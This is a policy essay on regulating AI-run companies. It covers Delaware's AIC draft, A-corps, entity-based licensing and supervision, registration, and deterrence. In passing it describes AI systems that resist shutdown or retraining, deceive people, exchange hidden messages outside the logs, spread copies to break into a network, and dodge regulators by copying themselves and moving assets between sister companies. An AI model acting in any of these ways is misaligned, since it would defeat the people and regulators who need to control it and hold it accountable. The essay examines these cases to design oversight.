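The draft's time limits also create problems. Each test can last up to 24 months and the sandbox closes 30 months after it opens, so only companies that start in the first six months can run a full-length test. But the company chapter gives AICs "perpetual duration", subject to other law, and doesn't list the end of a test among the events that dissolve them. The whole act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it, and the draft doesn't specify what happens to any AICs that still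 exist then.

### What a superintelligence ban could use

Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, argues that before the law can deal with AI agents, it needs, among other things, ways to identify who is responsible for a harm, trace its cause and make sure there is money to pay for it. An AIC would have a registered owner, signed records and minimum capital. A government enforcing a superintelligence ban would want all of these, as well as a purpose limit and a duty to be able to shut the agent down.

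The draft would also fit quite easily with a federal ban. An AIC may have any lawful purpose, so if Congress prohibited work on superintelligence, an AIC could no longer have that purpose. Officials could then suspend an offending company, and a court could dissolve it, without any change to Delaware's text. The committee could not exempt a company from the ban, because it can waive only state rules.

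Without such a ban, the draft does nothing to stop an AIC from developing superintelligence. It doesn't limit how capable an agent can be or how many copies can run, and banking is the only business it excludes. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", though he didn't believe a company would actually do that. The research firm could openly apply to work on better ways to train AI. The committee could refuse the application or approve it with a capability limit, but the draft doesn't require either.

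A company could also become more dangerous after admission. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change all three without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. For example, the summary "a language model that handles purchasing and sales" would describe both a mediocre model and the most capable one in the world. A ban would need to require a new application for a major upgrade.

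A larger difficulty is that forming an AIC is voluntary, and the companies a regulator most needs to know about would be the least likely to register. The invented laboratory, with its 3,000 employees and human directors, has no reason to become one. The research firm could use an ordinary LLC, which already gives its owners limited liability and doesn't require them to persuade a committee. For owners, the AIC mainly adds protection against claims that the company was merely their instrument. WHYY reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem".

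The sandbox might also be the only supervised stage. The committee, the audits and the sworn statement that the agent can be terminated are all in the sandbox chapter. If the legislature made only the company chapter permanent, AICs would still have to register, hold capital and sign records, but would no longer have to be able to switch off their agents.

### Argentina's version

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went much further in a *Financial Times* op-ed, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*. He proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run without needing a human shareholder, owner or director. Nobody would then be in the position of Delaware's member, so if such a company had attacked the hospital, there would be no owner to sue when the $3 million ran out.

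Argentina's bill is more cautious. It requires a human representative and a promoter, who sets up the company and has unlimited liability. After the attack, the hospital could claim the remaining $47 million from the promoter personally. A promoter with a house and savings to lose would have a strong reason to test the agent thoroughly or not to start the company.

A poor promoter would have much less to lose, and a founder could pay a nominee to take on the role. If the promoter had $100,000, the hospital would recover about 0.2% of what it was still owed. Unlimited liability would work better if the promoter also had to carry insurance. Neither a promoter nor an insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that supporters of a ban worry about, so a government would have to prevent the work in advance. The human representative could help, but only if they had the power and knowledge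 to stop the agents.

### Companies as a way to count agents

Arbel and colleagues want AI-run companies for a different reason, which is to tell agents apart. They imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up a family's internet connection. It starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the agent that approved the connection.

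To punish anyone for this, a court needs to know which human was behind the agent that did it. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. They think the law also needs "thick" identity, which picks out groups of AIs that persist over time and pursue the same goals. They compare the AI to a Wal-Mart employee who commits mass murder. It would be strange if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, because the employee knew about the plan and could most easily have prevented it. An AI may also act on aims that its owner neither chose nor knew about, so they want the law to be able to penalize the AI directly. They assume only that the AI responds to incentives, not that it is conscious.

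Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. A human founder forms the A-corp, and a public register lists its owners.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate that is unique to the company.
3. The manager passes limited permissions to other agents, for example to spend up to $500 on cloud computing.
4. If an agent signs a contract or spends money without the certificate, the law doesn't treat this as an act of the company.
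5. If an agent acts with the certificate and causes harm, the victim can sue the A-corp and find its owners.

This solves the problem of thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. Whatever an AI's goals are, it needs money and computing power, and the A-corp holds both. Its managers would therefore have a strong incentive to share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Companies that did this badly would waste their resources and go bankrupt. The survivors would behave more or less like single agents, so fines could deter them.

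Under the proposal, a regulator could treat 100,000 cooperating copies as one company if they all act under one certificate, without having to decide whether they are one system or many. The regulator could then limit that company's total computing power.

But the agents that broke into the network in the story didn't need a certificate, and an agent wouldn't need one to improve a training method either. A certificate matters when an agent needs something that the law provides, such as an enforceable contract. An agent would need a contract to rent chips, so it matters that Arbel and colleagues propose mandates at chokepoints such as computing power and access to American markets, rather than relying on companies to volunteer. These mandates are also their answer to LoPucki's worry that AI-run companies will move to the least regulated jurisdiction.

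The argument for thick identity is more doubtful. Researchers who worry about AI often warn that an agent with almost any goal will try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues see this as a source of leverage, because an AI with property can lose it, but the AI can also use that property to resist. Their account of bankruptcy also concerns the long run, and a badly run A-corp with a very capable AI might do irreparable damage before running out of money. That risk is minor for an agent like Luna, but it is nearly the whole problem with a superintelligence.

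Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would help prevent crime, while LoPucki predicted the opposite for AI-run companies. They disagree less than it seems, because LoPucki was mainly worried about companies with no human behind them, and an A-corp must have human owners whose names are public. Delaware's draft is weaker on this point because the public certificate names the member, which may be an LLC that doesn't disclose its own owners.

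### Recognition or prohibition

John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez argue for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). They think an attempt to prohibit AI-run companies would be unlikely to succeed. They expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach if the United States doesn't give such companies a legal form, whereas a recognized company would be visible and would give victims someone to sue.

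Both authors have an interest in the outcome. Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would run the sandbox. The state declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. Delaware would also benefit, because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". LoPucki expected this competition for fees to defeat any ban. These interests are a reason to check how much the argument establishes, though they don't make it wrong.

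The case for tolerating AI-run companies is convincing for small businesses. Anyone with a laptop and an account with an AI provider can have an agent run an online shop, and a law against this would be very hard to enforce because some owners would stop mentioning the agent. The argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because the most capable models need huge numbers of chips, which are harder to hide or move abroad than a company's registration. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are writing about commerce, and their case for tolerating AI-run shops doesn't imply that a government should tolerate an AI-run laboratory. A legislature could recognize AI-managed companies below some level of capability and prohibit work above it.

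Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three inventors of the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that humans would be safer if capable AIs had certain legal rights, mainly to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their view, an AI without rights whose goals differ from ours must expect humans to switch it off or retrain it. Humans must expect it to try to prevent this, so each side has a reason to attack first.

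Some invented payoffs illustrate this. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether the other stays peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides end up with 1 although they could have had 3. If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, and trade adds 2 to each side's payoff while peace lasts, then peace is worth 5 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour.

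Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because attacking is still the better choice against a neighbour that is about to attack. The result also depends on the extra 2 from trade. An AI that is good at research but needs humans to build power stations has a lot to gain from trade. A superintelligence might gain more by taking over the land and electricity that humans use, in which case its contracts wouldn't protect anyone. The argument is strongest for AIs that fall well short of superintelligence. It could be used to support a ban as easily as an alternative to one, since a ban would keep AIs in the range where they benefit from trading with humans.

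Delaware's AIC wouldn't test this idea, because it would change little from the agent's point of view, if the agent has one. The agent would have no property of its own, the member could take the profits, and the sandbox requires the member to be able to terminate the agent.

Most of the opposition is about liability. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to ask for documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Comer fears that the AIC would protect owners and investors from the consequences of harmful actions. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also thought the liability shield looked too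 generous. In response to an earlier version of this criticism, Patibanda-Sanchez said the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it.

The draft doesn't yet define that, as the hospital example shows. But ordinary companies also leave victims unpaid when they run out of money, and few people want to abolish limited liability. Comer's objection depends on the further claim that AI-run companies are more dangerous than others. This is plausible, because the shield would cover decisions that no human made, and an agent isn't afraid of prison. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, complained more broadly to WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, replied in effect that someone has to start,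 and that it would be irresponsible for the state where so many companies are registered to ignore the subject.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that legal recognition would give AIs access to financial and political systems, which concerns him more than unpaid debts. An AIC's agent would control a company that could hold money, buy property and sign contracts. In the United States, the company could probably also pay for political advertising, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on political speech if they act independently of candidates. A company's stated purpose could lawfully be to campaign against a superintelligence ban.

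Human-run AI companies can pay for such campaigns too, but a person at the company has to decide to. In an AIC the agent could decide alone, and the member might find out from the records. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but under the 2 June text of the Delaware House of Representatives draft, only the member can start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. It has no such rule for political spending.

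## Licensing and supervising companies instead of models

Forming an AIC is voluntary, so Delaware's admission committee would review only companies that chose to apply. A government that wants to oversee the most capable AI companies has to identify them by a feature they can't easily change, such as how much they spend. It then has to decide what to require of them and which humans will be responsible for the results.

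### Why Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers, whatever the details of their models. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office. The paper doesn't propose a ban on superintelligence or anything else, and it takes no position on how strict developers' duties should be.

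The case for regulating companies instead of models is mainly a criticism of model-based triggers, which apply a law to a company because one of its models has crossed a technical threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Around the same time, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gets better answers by thinking for longer. A training threshold doesn't count the computation used for that thinking. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold and still outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics.

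Training is also getting harder to measure. A law would have to specify whether to count the computation a company uses for generating artificial training data or for a run that fails and has to restart. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a puzzle about automated research, in which a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design and its developer uses the design to train a second model that stays below the threshold. The law would also have to specify whether the second model is covered because of where its design came from, and whether a third model designed by the second is covered too. They think such questions can be answered in too many ways. Different states would choose different answers, and companies would look for the most convenient.

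Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together. According to the paper, this isn't necessarily safer than running one large model, even though each small model needed less training. The same concern applies to the laboratory of 100,000 copies. A law could name dangerous abilities directly, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

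The other common approach is to regulate how AI is used. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that posting a job on social media might have required an assessment, since an algorithm chooses who sees the post. That objection is partly to one badly drafted bill. The paper's better argument is that a model may learn during training to deceive people, and the customers who later use it have little chance of noticing.

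### A billion dollars of research

The paper's sample text would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on computing, or combine the spending threshold with a test for models.

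Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. American law therefore tends to regulate drugs one by one and banks as institutions.

Disclosure would be among the mildest duties. A developer could have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and report big decisions in between. Because the duty would fall on the company, regulators would not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Stricter laws could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest could resemble the rules for nuclear power stations, with operating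 licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

A developer might divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests for common control in banking, and that there are so few frontier companies that such a split would be obvious.

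They worry more about the other objection, that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies well behind the frontier, which a spending trigger would miss. They reply that the largest developers would still need special rules, because the newest risks would appear there first. They admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies.

### Twelve people below the line

The invented research firm has 12 employees and rents 200,000 agents at $10 a day each. It spends $730 million a year on agents and $6 million on salaries, for a total of $736 million, so the sample trigger doesn't apply to it, even though its agents work as many hours as 840,000 full-time employees. A billion dollars a year would pay for 2,000 human researchers at $500,000 each, or about 274,000 agents working around the clock.

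Ten dollars a day is very cheap, however. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers suggest that eight hours of an agent's work costs closer to $200, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average. At that price the firm would spend about $44 billion a year, far above the line. The trigger would work well today, but it would stop working once the price fell to about $4.50. If prices fell tenfold each year, that would take about 20 months.

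Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a company-level trigger would need updating much less often than a model-level one, because the list of leading companies changes slowly. That is reasonable while research needs expensive staff and enormous training runs. Once agents do the research, the same budget buys more of it every year, so a spending trigger becomes more lenient without anyone amending it.

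*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives another reason to expect capable small companies. Pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is the first stage of training and has traditionally been the most expensive. If companies now gain more from other methods, such as letting models reason for longer, than from pretraining, more of them could reach the frontier. Caputo thinks European regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few well-known leaders to watch.

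Legislators could index the threshold to the price of computing, or count agent-hours instead of dollars. They could also set a much lower threshold for companies that use agents to do AI research, and require little from them beyond a report. This would bring in many harmless firms, but the regulator would at least know about the 12 people and their agents.

### The thresholds in California and New York

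California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

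The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law that starts in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

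The California and New York laws both combine a model trigger with a company trigger, a combination Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept as an intermediate step. The research firm falls outside both laws because it rents its agents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use other developers' models are not frontier developers.

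Suppose the firm then trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and sells nothing. It would become a frontier developer, but not a large one because it has no revenue. It would have to publish a report when it deployed the model, but both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it would never have to publish anything if only its own agents used the model. It would still have to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But New York can fine only large developers for failing to report, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

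California's legislators partly anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to update the law's definitions. It is supposed to keep the "large" category for well-resourced developers. A company with 200,000 researchers and little revenue would be well resourced in every other way.

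### Permission before acting

Under SB 53 a company can act first and report later. A licence reverses the order, because the company needs permission before it starts. For an AI laboratory, licensing might work like this:

1. The company applies. It names its owners and managers, describes its research and computing power, and explains how it would stop its agents.
2. The regulator tests the agents working together, interviews the people in charge and watches a shutdown. It can refuse the application.
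3. If it approves, the licence sets conditions, such as a maximum number of chips or a list of research that the company may not do.
4. Inspectors check that the company keeps to the conditions.
5. The company needs new permission for a major change, such as replacing its agents with a more capable model.
6. If the company breaks the conditions, the regulator can order changes, suspend the licence or withdraw it.

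New York's new rule resembles a licence but is much weaker. From January, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. But the act sets no standard for applicants and mentions no power to reject them. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company it applies to. The charter in the Sanders bill would be much closer to a licence.

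The contacts would not necessarily have any power, since their job is to receive questions from officials. Both states also require a developer's public report to describe how a "natural person" can communicate with the company, but neither requires that a natural person reply.

Licensing can let a regulator stop an operation before it causes harm. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The reactors had not had an accident, but the plant's permission to run depended on alert people at the controls. The plant stayed shut for about two years. An AI regulator could respond in much the same way to a company whose 12 employees approve decisions they don't understand, without having to prove that the company's agents had done any damage.

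The analogy is weaker at the application stage. A nuclear regulator can judge a proposed reactor against decades of engineering experience. Nobody has an equally reliable way to predict what a new AI model will do, so an AI regulator would approve some dangerous applications and refuse some safe ones. It would probably have to start with low limits and raise them as evidence came in.

Someone also has to remain responsible after a licence is withdrawn. The owner of an American nuclear plant who gives up the right to produce power must still keep the site safe until the regulator agrees that decommissioning is complete. Withdrawing an AI licence could similarly end a company's right to run agents while keeping its duty to guard the weights. This would help with the weakness in Delaware's draft, under which dissolving a company doesn't switch off its agent.

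### Supervisors who stay

Supervisors oversee a company while it holds a licence. They can ask for almost any document, attend meetings, question staff and decide for themselves what to investigate, whereas ordinary inspectors check compliance with a list of rules at fixed times. Peter Wills proposed this approach for AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), and would let supervisors prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a model.

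The most ambitious version is dedicated continuous supervision, in which a permanent team works on one company, gets to know it well and constantly receives information about it. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Large banks send supervisors some figures daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, and supervisors follow up with meetings and occasional deep investigations.

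An AI company's supervisors could receive data from its internal monitoring systems and read its agents' written reasoning. They would normally start by examining how the company manages risk, then look more closely at anything surprising, for example by trying to repeat a safety test. They would have little reason to take a copy of the model weights, since that would only create another copy that someone could steal.

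The best reason to license and supervise companies instead of models is the speed of automated research. Most safety testing takes place around a model's release, but a laboratory may use the model for months before then to develop the next one. If the laboratory's agents make 40,000 decisions a day, they will have made about 3.6 million by the time a quarterly report arrives.

Bank supervisors can also act too late. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. On 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The next day California's regulator closed the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took control of it. An AI supervisor would need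 similar power to act overnight, and an organization ready to take charge of the chips and weights.

Automation would make some parts of supervision easier. Bank supervisors can read company emails but can't hear unrecorded conversations. Agents mostly communicate in writing, so a supervisor could search nearly everything they had told each other. She could also ask a thousand copies of an agent the same question and compare the answers. But the OpenAI agents that exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages show that the official logs may be incomplete. Interviews also have limits, because a supervisor can judge whether a banker seems to believe his explanation of a decision, while an agent may give a fluent explanation that has little to do with why it acted.

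A team of 20 supervisors would outnumber the research firm's staff but would still need software to read most of the records. If that software used the same model as the agents, it might miss the same problems they do.

Supervisors can also become too friendly with the companies they watch, or hope for a job there. Banking regulators try to prevent this by moving supervisors between institutions and requiring a waiting period before a company can hire them. A company with 12 employees would have few jobs to offer, but it could afford to pay very well.

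Cost limits how many companies can be supervised this way. Twenty supervisors for each of six companies is 120 people, which any large country could afford. If a thousand small firms became dangerous, supervising them at the same ratio would take 20,000 people. New York is starting with far fewer. Its AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

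### Senior managers and software

Fines on a company don't always worry the people who run it. Since 2016, British regulators have therefore had to approve each of a bank's senior managers. Each manager has a written statement of the parts of the business they are responsible for. If something goes wrong there, the regulator can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

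In April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB properly checked whether its main supplier was ready. He was responsible for deciding how much to trust the people who wrote the code, not for reading it himself.

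One person at an automated company can't review 40,000 decisions a day, but she can decide how many agents to run, what they may do without approval, and how often to test the shutdown procedure. A regulator could judge whether those choices were reasonable even if the person who made them never saw the decision that caused the harm.

The scheme doesn't work if the senior manager is an AI agent. A regulator could interview the agent before approving it, but the owner might install a different model the following week. An agent has no savings or career to lose. Banning it from the industry would have little effect if another company could run the same model under a new name, and banning every copy would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

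The simplest solution is to approve only humans as senior managers and to make one of them responsible for each important function, including those that agents perform. Regulators would have to refuse people who would hold the title in name only, perhaps for a fee. They could ask candidates to explain the company's work without help from AI, and could reject anyone whose share of that work was too large for one person to oversee. This would limit how far a company could automate, because a company that wanted more agents might have to find more people able to take responsibility for them.

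British law also makes it a crime for senior managers to take decisions that cause a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. The offence covers managers who don't take steps they could have taken to stop such a decision, so it could in principle apply to someone who let an agent decide. But prosecutors have to show that the manager knew of the risk that the bank would fail. In an automated company, this would give managers a reason not to read the agents' reports, because those who never read them would be the hardest to convict.

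### Principles first, rules later

A regulator also has to decide how precise its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, such as that advanced AI should be safe and secure. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how companies apply them, while governments urgently hire people with the necessary skills. The requirements would become more specific as everyone learned what worked.

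Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. If a rule required a human to spend five minutes on every important decision, the research firm could comply by hiring 417 people to look at a screen for five minutes at a time without understanding the decisions. A principle that people must understand the company's important decisions would be harder to satisfy this way, but somebody would have to judge whether they did.

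Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind their advice and accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these are wrong. One assumption is that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices, even though their incentives differ from the public's. In a fully automated company, agents would be inventing the practices that are supposed to control them, which is a good reason for a few firm rules from the start, such as a shutdown test that the regulator designs and carries out. Schuett and colleagues think some requirements could already be rules, so their advice is compatible with this.

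A ban would need more precision than supervision does, because a prosecutor seeking a prison sentence needs a definition that the defendant could have understood beforehand. Without such a definition, a supervisor can still tell a company that its oversight isn't good enough and ask for a better plan within days.

### Registering models and agents

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) would begin with a national register of the most advanced models, a more modest measure than a licence. She and two co-authors proposed the register in 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose how much computation and data they had used, what tests they had run and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks, but they wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. The register is meant to let officials see what exists before they decide what to regulate.

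Enforcement would rely partly on customers. Hadfield would penalize businesses that bought AI services without checking the model's registration, much as employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Software might check the registration automatically at each use. If officials found a serious danger, they could use what she calls an "off-switch", suspending the registration to quickly cut off the model's legal market.

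If the research firm rents its agents from a registered provider, a suspension would immediately make its whole workforce illegal to use. But if it downloads a model and runs it on its own chips, there is no seller to cut off. Hadfield leaves open whether companies should have to check registration when they use a model purely internally. A superintelligence ban would have to require this check, since internal research is the activity that matters most, and someone outside the company would need to verify it.

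She also proposes registering agents, so that anyone who deals with one can find a person or business to sue. Officials could revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law. Like the certificates in the A-corp proposal, registration gives an agent that needs to sign contracts a reason to behave. Registration is less useful inside a laboratory, where agents mostly work with each other and may exist for only a few minutes. It would be simpler to register the company and require it to report how many agents it runs.

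New York will soon have a version of this for companies. It opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The White House's deadlines

In December 2026, the federal government obtained commitments that also apply to companies rather than models. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord in September that contained no dates. After they met the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, the White House published a timetable on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

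| Deadline | Commitment by each company |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up a safety team inside the company to keep watch on its models |
| End of 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members to check compliance |

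The commitments are voluntary, and they specify when the companies will hire auditors but not when the auditors must finish. They still go further than New York's RAISE Act in one respect, because the Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks but doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this problem, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government decide what results it wants, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license private regulators to work out the technical requirements and check that AI companies met them. Companies could choose among these regulators, but a regulator could lose its licence if its methods didn't achieve the government's results. The auditors that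 the six companies are hiring face no such risk under the White House timetable.

A board committee and a safety team could also give a supervisor people to question, at least while humans sit on them. But the timetable doesn't require the safety team to be human, so a company could claim to have kept its promise if it assigned a thousand AI agents to the team by 31 December.

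## Enforcing the law against a company that can copy itself

People at a company keep their promises to auditors and regulators partly because they would suffer for breaking them. Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that a company run entirely by AI may have nobody who would suffer in this way. Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the paper comes from one side of the debate.

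Natural persons have rights that nobody has to grant them, whereas corporations and other juristic persons have rights because they are useful. Hoel and Aguirre think current AI is probably not conscious, and that even if it were, it would lack the unified and lasting consciousness that would make it a natural person. They also oppose treating it as a juristic person, because they expect AIs to use almost any rights to gain more.

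The machine corporation, or M-corp, could get around both objections without anyone deciding the question. Companies have gradually won many of the rights that people have, and *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) points out that an AI that runs a company inherits them all. Unlike a human manager, the AI doesn't fear prison.

### Thousands of sister companies

Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps doing business in the United States or the European Union while registered in the Marshall Islands, which already allows decentralized autonomous organizations. When regulators pursue one, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any assets a court could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker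 runs many fake identities on a computer network. Unlike those identities, the M-corps would be real companies with a right to sue.

Nobody has seen such a group, and human owners already use each of these tactics. An M-corp would need less effort to use them, because it can start another copy of its software, while a human-run group has to find managers for each new company and persuade them to take part. If a regulator needs six months to close one company and the group needs a day to open another, the group can open about 180 in the meantime.

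The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objects that corporations already behave like non-human intelligences, pursuing profit for shareholders whatever the damage to people. Prison isn't much of a threat to many executives either. In the United States, only one Wall Street executive, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, went to prison over the 2008 financial crisis. Still, even a small chance of prison can matter a lot to an executive, while an M-corp can ignore it.

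### When a fine deters

Suppose a company cares only about money. It gains B by breaking a rule, and p is the chance that a court punishes it. The fine is F, and A is the value of the assets that the court can reach when it tries to collect. The company breaks the rule if:

B > p × (the lesser of F and A)

Take a gain of $10 million, a 30% chance of punishment and a fine of $50 million:

| Reachable assets (A) | Most the court can collect | Expected penalty | Does the fine deter? |
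|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50 million | $15 million | Yes |
| $33.3 million | $33.3 million | $10 million | Break-even |
| $20 million | $20 million | $6 million | No |
| $5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | No |

The fine deters a rich company, but not one with $5 million, the poorest in the table. With a 30% chance of punishment and a $10 million gain from the offence, a company is deterred only if the court can reach more than about $33 million of its assets ($10 million ÷ 0.3). Raising the fine to $5 billion would make no difference to the poorest company, because it can't pay more than it has. Even certain punishment wouldn't deter it, because it would lose $5 million and gain $10 million. This assumes that the gain has left the company before the court rules. If the money were still there, the court could reach $15 million, but the expected penalty would be only $4.5 million.

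Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies to any defendant who can't pay. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that is its own legal person. The manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but the victim would get nothing from the car if it had no assets. The office of Argentina's president, the Presidencia de la Nación, defends AI-run companies on the ground that legal personhood lets an organization have its own net worth. That helps victims only if the money stays in the company. To deter this offence, a minimum-capital rule like the one in Delaware's draft would have to require more than $33 million, which would prevent the tea shop from opening.

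Closing the company adds to the penalty, because the owners also lose its future profits. Suppose the company with $5 million expects to earn another $40 million. A 30% chance of losing everything is then an expected loss of 0.3 × $45 million, or $13.5 million, which is enough to deter it.

Copying removes this deterrent. If a sister company can start the same software the next morning and keep 90% of the business, the group loses only $4 million of its future profits. The expected penalty falls to 0.3 × $9 million, or $2.7 million, and breaking the rule becomes profitable again. Human owners can also reopen under another name, but their staff and customers have to agree to follow them.

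One response is to let the agents themselves own assets that they could lose. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, explores whether this would make them more careful, either because they feared losing what they had or because they wanted to build more wealth. She presents this as a test of an idea and doesn't recommend it. An agent might not fear losing its assets, though, if it could first transfer them to a copy that shares its goals.

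### What personal liability adds

The threat of prison works on a manager even if the company is broke, because her decision doesn't depend on the company's assets. Suppose she would get a $200,000 bonus for breaking the rule and has a 10% chance of going to prison for it. She does better to refuse if avoiding the sentence is worth more than $2 million to her. For a long sentence, such as the 20 years in the Sanders bill, it surely is for most people.

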